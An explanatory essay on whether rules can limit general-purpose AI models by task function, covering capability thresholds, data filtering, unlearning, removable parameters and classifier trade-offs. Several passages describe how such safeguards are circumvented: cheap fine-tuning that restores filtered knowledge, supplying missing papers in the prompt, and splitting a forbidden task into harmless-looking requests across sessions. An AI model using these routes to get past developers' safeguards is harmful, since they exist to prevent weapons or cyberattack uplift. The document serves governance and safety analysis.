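# Limiting AI autonomy by task function when models are general-purpose

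## What a limit on an AI system can attach to

Many rules for artificial intelligence restrict one kind of work and leave the system otherwise free. For instance, a treaty might forbid machines to choose targets in war, and a software company might stop its model from writing attack code. Regulators developed much of this approach for systems that did only one thing. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers build such systems by collecting examples of a task with the right answers attached and training the system to reproduce those answers. The developer of a general-purpose model instead trains it to fill in missing words across a huge body of text, and the resulting model performs many kinds of task competently, though nobody built it for any one of them. Adapting it to a new job takes an instruction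 or some further training, whereas an older system would usually need rebuilding. People therefore disagree about whether a rule against one kind of work can be effective when the same model does the forbidden work about as well as the permitted work.

### One agent, three jobs

A coding agent is a general-purpose language model with software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and look at the results. An AI company might give one agent three jobs: fixing a bug in the company's billing program, looking for exploitable flaws in someone else's server, and improving the training code for the company's next model. Most people would want different rules for the three jobs, but the agent does much the same thing from minute to minute in each. It reads unfamiliar code, guesses where the program departs from what its author meant, tries something and reads the output.

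Real models already come close to this range. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious security flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these findings to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". In its risk report on the model, Anthropic describes using it heavily within the company for coding and data generation.

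### Five things a rule can name

**Function** is what a piece of work is for or does in its setting. A function-based limit applies when someone uses a system for a named function or intends it for one. In the server search, the same list of flaws can serve as a security audit or as preparation for a break-in, depending on whether the server's owner asked for the search and who receives the list. Both of these facts lie outside the agent's output.

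Lawmakers mostly prohibit conduct, which is slightly narrower than function because a function-based limit can also bind a provider who only intends a use, as the EU's purpose-based rules do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions and finds them concentrated in areas such as manipulation and children's safety, where existing law already forbids the underlying conduct and lawmakers need only amend it to cover the AI version. Prohibitions on a capability have no such precedent in domestic AI law, and only a handful of the jurisdictions have them.

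Limiting an AI system by function also requires someone to decide where each function begins and ends. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examine a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI systems making consequential decisions in hiring and other fields. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that, on their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment for using a language model to help draft a job description.

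**Capability** is what a model can do if someone asks and supplies the tools, whether or not anyone does. The agent can find exploitable flaws even when it is fixing the billing program or sitting idle. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule requires extra safeguards, whatever people use the model for. Several AI companies have adopted such thresholds in their own policies. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can measure early but which indicates danger only roughly. A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. They consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three and the hardest to apply, because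 estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

**Autonomy** is how much a system decides and does without a person choosing or approving each step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades it on six levels, from a system that can act only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Autonomy and capability can vary independently. A highly capable coding agent has low autonomy if an engineer must approve every command. A much weaker model that corrects spelling in code comments all night, unattended, has high autonomy despite its low capability. Requiring approval doesn't reduce the coding agent's capability, and it is a useful check only to the extent that the engineer understands the commands.

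The **user** is the person or organisation directing the system. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes such "selective access" as a strategy the leading AI companies are converging on.

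**Tools and authority** are what the system can act through and what it has permission to act on. A network connection or a password is a tool, and a server owner's consent is authority. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals fuller access to its models, shows that authority is separate from the user's identity. An approved organisation may run the models on its own code, products and infrastructure, but it needs further approval for the same staff to do the same work with the same model on a customer's systems.

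Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "efficacy" to mean a system's power to affect its surroundings, which they treat as separate from autonomy. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. They note that the profile of a single underlying model "may vary hugely" with its tools and environment. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, where testers had explicitly directed it to attack and given it network access. A rule can also take efficacy into account through a usage threshold, which depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can reach, rather than on ability alone.

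Applied to the coding agent, the five lead to quite different rules:

| The rule attaches to | Example | What the example still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Function | No searching for flaws in order to attack | The same search as a commissioned audit |
| Capability | Extra safeguards for any model able to break into well-defended systems | Any job at all by a model below that level |
| Autonomy | An engineer approves every command | Any job the engineer is willing to approve |
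| User | Only vetted security staff get the version without filters | Whatever those staff choose to do with it |
| Tools and authority | No connection beyond the company's own machines | Finding flaws in any code that someone copies onto those machines |

Rules in use often attach to several of these at once. Anthropic lets every user of its general models look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, a rule that depends on both the task and the user's authority over the code. Its classifiers may still interrupt work such as testing whether an exploit succeeds. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start from the developer instead. Their sample statute covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general models, and its duties could then reach the company's activities as a whole.

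The literature uses these terms more loosely than they are defined here. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) includes among its 27 protective measures "capability restrictions", by which it means limits on a deployed model's autonomy and tool use. It lists deleting an ability from the model separately, as "unlearning".

### When a limit is stable

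A limit is stable if it passes three tests:

- An enforcer can recognise a breach.
- The permitted tasks do not add up to the forbidden one.
- The line still holds when models improve.

Safeguards vary in how accurately they recognize misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes measuring this by dividing the chance that a measure correctly flags a misuse by the chance that it wrongly flags a legitimate use. Even when this ratio is high, most flagged requests can be legitimate if misuse is rare. Suppose that one request in a thousand serves an attack, and that a filter stops 90% of those requests and 2% of legitimate ones. The ratio is 45, but only about 4% of the stopped requests come from attackers. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

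The adding-up test matters because most forbidden jobs have harmless parts. Someone who wants the server search done could ask one copy of the agent which software the server runs, and ask another, in a separate session, to review that software for errors. Neither request looks like an attack. Limits on capability must pass this test too. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, one a highly capable autonomous agent without dangerous biological knowledge and the other a much weaker model that has it. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone.

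Anthropic's biology safeguards show how a limit can widen as models improve. For a long time the company blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons, which was close to limiting a single function. By the launch of Fable 5, it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and partly because it worried about well-resourced malicious actors. It therefore diverted most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, though it said it hoped to narrow the restriction again.

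### The argument against function-based limits

The case that function-based limits on general-purpose models are unstable has four premises:

1. One competence serves both permitted and forbidden tasks.
2. A developer cannot remove that competence for one function alone.
3. An enforcer often cannot tell the function from the work itself.
4. A limit that neither removes the competence nor recognises its use will fail.

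If all four premises are true, a function-based limit fails wherever the enforcer cannot identify the function by looking at the work. Because premise 3 is qualified by "often", the argument does not show that every such limit fails.

Security work is the standard example of premise 1. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes cybersecurity as "inherently dual use". The abilities a defender uses to find and repair a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. How far the premise extends beyond security depends on how much of a model's ability is common to all its tasks, which makes the evidence for a general factor behind its test scores relevant.

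Under Premise 2, developers can still make a model worse at a topic. OpenAI, for example, filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. This becomes a problem when a permitted task needs the skill that was removed. If the bug in the billing program is a memory error of the kind attackers exploit, an agent that can no longer recognise such errors can't fix it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it left the ability in the model and put a filter in front of it.

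For premise 3, Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack "this network". The user may be a criminal, or a security professional looking for weaknesses to repair, and the developer often lacks the context to tell which. The premise matters most for rules that apply in advance, because a filter has to act on the current conversation, whereas a prosecutor can work from a victim, a motive and server logs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates such rules from enforcement after the fact, which it expects to remain the main way of policing illicit conduct that AI enables.

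Premise 4 joins the others to the conclusion. It treats removal and recognition as the only two ways in which a limit can work.

Accepting the argument would not by itself justify rules aimed at models. Wang and colleagues also start from the generality of these systems, but they recommend that regulation target use cases and impact. They reason that a general model's many uses have no common purpose, so a rule for the model itself would have to rely mostly on technical properties, such as its size or the computation behind it, which often predict harm poorly.

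### The main reply

The main reply rejects premise 4. A function may need access or authority as well as competence, and someone may be able to withhold the access even if the model already has the competence. For example, an agent cannot break into a server it has no way to reach, however skilled it is.

Chemical controls are an older example of the same idea. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers in 2021 took a drug-discovery program, reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules, and within hours had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, using an ordinary laptop. They had built the program from public data and software, so others could have done the same. But the molecules can't harm anyone until someone makes them. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that controls outside AI probably matter more, such as requiring chemical-synthesis companies to screen their orders.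 They note that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention largely restrict chemicals and their precursors, not knowledge of their toxicity. Influence campaigns on social media similarly depend on accounts that look authentic.

Withholding access can block a forbidden function without blocking permitted work only if the function needs something the work does not. Searching another organisation's live server requires a connection to it, but fixing a billing program does not. Improving the next model requires the training code and computers to run it on, but an engineer who asks the agent to fix an ordinary bug in that code may already have given it both.

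## How much of a model's competence is shared across tasks

Premise 1 of the argument against function-based limits is that one competence serves both permitted and forbidden tasks. If so, models that score well on one kind of task should usually score well on others. Premise 2 is that a developer cannot remove that competence for one function alone. Test scores are poor evidence on this second premise because developers built the tested models to be good at everything. Researchers have instead tested it by training models with one subject left out.

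### The one-factor model

Factor analysis is a statistical method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence tests. Suppose a researcher has the scores of many AI models on many tests, and rescales each test so that the average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The simplest version of the method then splits each score into two parts:

score of model *i* on test *j* = (loading of test *j* × general level of model *i*) + remainder

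The general level, which researchers call the general factor, is one number per model, again with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is one number per test, and it is high if the test tracks the general level closely. The remainder is everything else, such as luck or a model's particular strength on that test. The method assumes that remainders on different tests are unrelated.

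For example, if a coding test has a loading of 0.9, a medical test 0.8 and a video test 0.6, a model with a general level of 1.5 should score 1.35, 1.20 and 0.90. If it scores 1.75, 1.20 and 0.30 instead, its remainders are +0.40, 0 and −0.60, so it is better at code and worse at video than expected from its general level.

The figures that researchers usually report can be calculated from the loadings. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that the general factor accounts for, which here is 81%, 64% and 36%, or about 60% on average. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives the correlation between them, which is 0.72 for coding and medicine. The coding scores alone could therefore be used to predict about half of the variation in the medical scores (0.72 squared is 0.52).

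Many studies instead use principal-component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. The main difference, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, is that a factor model gives each test its own error term, whereas a principal component absorbs some of that error. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

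### Evidence from test scores

Most studies find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten standard tests, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every test had a loading above 0.76 on that factor, so under the one-factor model any two tests correlate at about 0.58 or more. *One Capability or Many* (2026) reports that, for a set of recent frontier models, the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. This is equivalent to the variation in 9.53 of the roughly twelve tests, whereas the largest component in random data of the same shape would rarely capture more than 1.79 tests' worth.

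*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives an even higher share, 90%, but for only 19 models on five tests. The 66% it cites for comparison, which Ilić and Gignac found for 591 models in 2024, is probably the better guide. Also in 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used a few such components to predict how larger models would perform, and Ren and colleagues found that many tests meant to measure safety mostly tracked general capability.

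Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets a lower figure. Its 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put the first component at about half of the variation in scores. The data covered a wider mix of tasks than most, including video games, computer-aided design and operating a desktop computer, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. In a separate analysis, it compared how pairs of tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and not much lower, at 0.68, for tests in different categories, such as coding and maths.

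These correlations come partly from comparing models released years apart. As Epoch AI points out, almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, so tests that cover many years of models tend to agree. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children of all ages, but much less among children of the same age. A rule has to deal with the models in use at one time, and among those the general factor probably explains less of the variation in scores than it does in the headline figures.

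Models also have strengths and weaknesses that their general level of capability doesn't explain. The second component in Epoch AI's 2025 data, though only borderline significant, had high weights for agentic work, such as office tasks in a simulated company, and negative weights for understanding video and for the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Epoch's index summarises each model's capability in a single number. Although *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, accepts that one model may lead in coding and trail in another domain, the number still predicts most scores well.

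*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a more extreme example, with almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of writing short programs and a test of difficult general knowledge. But it computed some correlations from as few as five models, so this one is weak evidence by itself.

The number of factors a study finds also depends on its tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are too narrow to cover the relevant abilities. If no test uses a skill, or if every test uses it equally, factor analysis cannot separate it from the rest.

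Even a correct overall score can hide a weakness in one domain. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the European Commission, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a model in four cognitive domains and combining the results, and they consider several kinds of average. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth. Its ordinary average is 0.70, but its harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence, is 0.30. The choice of average therefore matters for regulators who want to use such indexes as thresholds.

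For premise 1, it matters why the scores correlate. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce much the same scores. Epoch takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and Claude did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

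If each ability depends on its own training, a developer could impose a function-based limit by not training the model for the forbidden ability, but if abilities draw on a shared competence, leaving one out would make the model worse at everything.

### Three ways to withhold a subject

The most common approach, unlearning, trains a finished model a little further to damage its handling of one subject. A standard method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on text about that subject and holds it steady on other text. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) explains why unlearning often damages more than the target subject. A model spreads what it learns from a text across many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most parameters carry information from many texts.

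Filtering starts earlier, with the training data. The developer runs a classifier over the data, discards whatever it flags and trains a new model on the rest. The main difficulty is deciding what belongs to the subject being removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that the word "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the text around it. They also recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. Their method therefore removes individual tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps the rest of the document.

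A third approach lets the model learn the subject, but only in a part that the developer can later delete. It grew out of *Gradient Routing* (2024), which controls which parameters each piece of training text may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe an improved version that works in three steps:

1. The developer reserves a small share of the parameters for the forbidden subject.
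2. When the model trains on text about that subject, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, the developer switches them off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Reserving some parameters for a forbidden subject has an advantage over filtering when the labels are poor. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. A filter that missed this text would have left all 144 million tokens of it in the training data. With reserved parameters, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise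 in Spanish, even the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters.

### What else the model loses

The largest public experiment in filtering training data is by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, which first appeared in 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the filter. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. The strict filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder filter sent some of those documents to a classifier, which could restore harmless ones. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

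EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* reports that the strict filter cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 43.0% to 35.4%, where guessing would give 25%. In a version of the test that did not show the answer options side by side, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, no better than guessing. The average over four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%, though accuracy on one of them, a broad test of factual knowledge, fell by 1.7 points. But the unfiltered model was also weak in hazardous biology, so the filter had only modest competence to remove.

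Anthropic found a smaller effect in the same direction. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost a third of its above-chance accuracy. They found no significant loss in code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge, but when they made the filter too aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell first. Adding a second classifier, which had done best on artificial examples, slightly raised the weapons score. They suggest that harm is hard to define in a short instruction to a classifier.

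Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a closer pair of subjects. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted unseen medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about thirty. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical examinations and slightly worse than normal in biology, but no worse in other sciences or in the humanities.

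With removable parameters, too, the side effects fall mainly on neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forbidden subject. After they deleted the removable parameters, the model predicted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment better than a model trained without any articles on biology or those subjects, but it predicted biology articles worse. Filtering only the biology articles out of the training data preserved the neighbouring subjects better, but left the model with more knowledge of biology. The removable-parameter method also slowed general training by 5–6%.

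*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each subject. In a model of 800 million parameters, deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering would have, with almost no loss of general ability. Because a developer can keep or delete each of the four modules, one training run gives sixteen possible versions of the model. A vetted virology laboratory could receive a version with only the virology module.

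Removal on this scale contradicts the strongest form of premise 2. If every ability depended on one indivisible competence, nobody could reduce a model to guessing in medicine without also making it worse at physics. But these models are small by current standards, and most of the experiments measure how well a model predicts text or answers factual questions. Few involve long tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

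### How long the removal lasts

A subject may seem to be gone when the model has only stopped showing it. Researchers check by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further, on text about the missing subject and seeing how soon it catches up with a normal model. Shilov and colleagues did this for their Wikipedia models:

| How the developer withheld biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
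|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Removable parameters | 92 million tokens |

An ordinary model trained on the whole Wikipedia training set would see roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Each model in the last two rows needed about two-thirds of that amount, which suggests that it was learning the subject again. The unlearned model needed less than a tenth, so it had probably retained most of its biology knowledge.

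At a larger scale, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Whether this is enough depends on who has the model. If its weights (the file of trained parameters) stay on the developer's servers, an outsider can fine-tune it only as the developer allows. Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs under $100. They base this on a single attack run of about ten hours on one high-end chip at $5 an hour,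 or $50. Since O'Brien and colleagues' models had not fully caught up after such a run, a full reversal probably costs more, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model.

Data may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the hazardous-biology papers and tests they used came from a project that had cost over $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. The expense of collecting data offers no protection when the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences, leaving out all viral proteins. This made the models worse at viral proteins and left them about as good at others. Fine-tuning on sequences from public databases then restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

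Training on permitted data can also restore part of a forbidden ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model improved with the same data, so a gap remained. But a limit on what a model can do depends on its absolute performance, which rose even though the fine-tuning data included no viral proteins.

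The same distinction matters as models grow. In all three studies that tested filtering across a range of model sizes, it looks more effective at larger sizes because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size widens. But Roland and colleagues add that their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues' figures show both effects. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered version improved about a third as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The third test of a stable limit is whether it still works as models improve. A filter that only slows the improvement passes this test for a while, and then the developer has to filter more.

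### Supplying the missing information

A model can also use information it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with a summary of the right research paper. The filtered models did badly without the summaries, but when the prompt included them, they did well, as the unfiltered models did. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and find the answer in it.

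They could block this by adding circuit breaking, further training that disrupts the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues argued that someone with a search tool gained little from the model, since they could read the search results directly. In autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) called this a mistake that came from thinking about chatbots. He writes that he knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that run his experiments day and night. An agent that can search, read and carry out a long plan is useful to an expert and more so to a novice, even if it starts without the facts. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for models with public weights.

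A capable model might not need the passage. One commenter on O'Brien's original announcement suggested that a model without the concept of a bomb might still work out a design if asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. It would use the same reasoning that makes it useful in chemistry or engineering. In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' method, one reply to this kind of worry was that rebuilding a subject from the prompt could take millions of tokens of reading, which a developer running the model on its own servers could notice. So removal makes misuse slower and more visible, but it protects less as models get better at reasoning and cheaper to run.

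### Which functions look separable

Functions look separable when they depend on rare knowledge. Each of GRAM's four subjects made up about 0.25% of the training text for the 800-million-parameter model, and a model can't easily infer the properties of a particular virus from the other 99%. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out some families of viruses had little effect on a model's performance on the families that stayed in the data. The model had to learn each family largely from that family's own sequences. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for scientific facts because they are precise and come from few documents. Filtering has worked much less reliably for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge.

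Other functions rest mainly on reasoning, coding and planning. Improving the next model's training code, for example, takes much the same skills as the coding agent's ordinary jobs. Choosing targets in war probably overlaps with permitted work in a similar way. The system has to recognise objects and weigh reports, as it would in rescue work, and it learns the facts about a particular target from sensors and messages, which training filters can't affect. A developer therefore has no distinctive body of text to leave out that would prevent either function without also damaging permitted ones.

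Finding software flaws takes both specialist knowledge and general skill with code. Cybersecurity was one of the subjects Roland and colleagues removed, but they measured success by how well the model predicted security texts. A model could predict such texts badly and still detect a memory error in a program. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

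O'Brien expected that it would be hard to separate hacking from ordinary programming, though he had expected the same of biology. The Chinese company Moonshot has since said that it filtered the training data of a new Kimi model to curb its hacking ability, but a commenter on O'Brien's 2026 post thought the results on the company's own private tests looked "pretty weak". A more informative experiment would train two strong coding models that differ only in the security material in their training data, and compare how well they attack and repair unfamiliar software.

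## When the permitted and the forbidden task are the same work

A developer can leave an ability in a model and still limit how people use it, as long as someone can recognise the forbidden use. Premise 3 of the argument against function-based limits is that an enforcer often cannot tell what function a task serves by looking at the work. How often this happens depends on the kind of work and on which of three problems affects the line between permitted and forbidden tasks.

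### Three ways a function line fails

The simplest failure occurs when a permitted task and a forbidden one are the same work with different aims. A defender and an attacker may both search a program for flaws, and the request, the code and the model's answer can be identical. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples from biology, including live vaccines, which scientists develop by growing the pathogen they hope to prevent, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Office work can also be ambiguous. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a spear-phishing message, a fraudulent email tailored to one recipient, may read much like a marketing email.

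A line between permitted and forbidden tasks can also fail because harmless tasks add up to the forbidden result. *Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) compares this to classified information, where facts that seem innocuous individually can reveal a secret when combined. A filter that judges each request separately won't detect the combination.

Drift is more gradual, because permitted work crosses the line in small extensions that are each a reasonable next step. When a defender finds a possible flaw, the surest way to test whether it is real is often to exploit it. OpenAI describes security work in which defenders "may need to go beyond analysis" and confirm, in a controlled environment, that an attack would succeed. Anthropic puts validating flaws in the lowest tier of its programme for security professionals and developing exploits in the next tier up. An engineer could easily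 go from validating a flaw to developing an exploit in an afternoon without changing purpose.

A record of everything a user has asked helps catch permitted requests that add up to a forbidden task or gradually drift toward one, because the pattern may be visible across many requests. It helps much less when the permitted and forbidden tasks involve the same work, since even a complete record may be consistent with either purpose.

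None of these failures requires a general-purpose model. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues published a case in which two researchers turned a drug-discovery program into a toxin generator. The program did only one job. It had to predict toxicity to avoid toxic molecules, and the same prediction could be used to seek them out. Removing that knowledge in training would have made the program worse at its permitted job. A general-purpose model can do many such pairs of tasks, so the problem comes up more often, but a regulator who allowed only narrow tools would still face it.

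### Misuse prevented and use lost

If the work doesn't reveal the aim, a developer can restrict the ability for everyone, restrict it for some people, or wait and respond to harm. To analyze this choice, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) divide misuse into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain: someone gets the means and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. They generally prefer to intervene late, because more facts are available by then, such as what the person did with the model's output. A restriction on the model itself comes at the start of the chain, when the developer knows least.

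Nearly every restriction also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios:

trade-off = value ratio × targetedness ratio

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses flagged ÷ share of uses flagged) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

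"Uses" here means legitimate uses, and the "effect" is the share of the harm or value that a restriction removes from the requests it flags. The definition in words inverts the targetedness ratio, so the formula is the safer guide. Multiplying the terms gives the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost. A restriction does more good than harm if the result is above 1.

Nobody can measure most of these quantities well. Anderljung and Hazell therefore also give three conditions that favour restricting a capability as well as its uses: measures later in the chain are not effective enough, the potential harm is large, and the capability can be restricted in a targeted way.

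Biology clearly meets the first two conditions. They argue that harm from a chemical attack is hard to limit once the attack has begun, and that the attacker would ideally be punished while still planning it. This applies at least as strongly to a contagious pathogen. However, restrictions on biology are hard to target precisely. Anthropic expected many false positives from its broad block on biology in Fable 5, but it thought misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative, waiting for better safeguards, would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

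The case for restriction is weaker in security. Owners can patch their systems, and in the United States unauthorised access to a network can bring up to ten years in prison. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a defender with the same tools as the attacker might eventually become invulnerable, if flawless code is possible. Blocking the wrong person also does more harm here, because a flaw that a defender would have repaired stays open to attackers. But they wrote in 2023, when the malware that language models produced was often unsophisticated. Models that find thousands of serious flaws give defenders less time to patch, so the potential harm is larger and the later measures are less dependable than they were then.

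### Why most flags are wrong

Targeting is hard partly because misuse is rare, perhaps much rarer than the one request in a thousand in the earlier example. If a model receives 1,000,000 requests and 1 in 10,000 is forbidden, then 100 are forbidden and 999,900 are legitimate. A classifier that catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones would stop 99 forbidden requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so just under 1% of its 10,098 flags would be correct.

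The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of requests that are forbidden, *t* is the share of forbidden requests that the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. When *p* is very small, improving *t* hardly matters. In the example, catching every forbidden request would add one correct flag. For half of the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, the same level as *p*.

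The example also assumes a good classifier, one that is 99 times as likely to flag a forbidden request as a legitimate one. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that flagged 26% of AI-written passages and 9% of human-written ones, a ratio of less than 3. They expected filters on image generators to produce many more false positives than true positives. Such filters can miss a violent image if the user asks for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid", and can block a harmless request because it contains "breast stroke".

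A filter may be worth having even if most of the requests it blocks are legitimate. The example filter blocks 101 legitimate requests for each forbidden one. If blocking a request removes all its harm or value, the filter breaks even when an average misuse does 101 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. Serious help with a biological weapon would far exceed that ratio, and help with a petty nuisance would probably fall below it. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, makes the filter easier to justify. If legitimate users then lose only a tenth of the value and attackers still get nothing useful, the break-even ratio falls to about 10.

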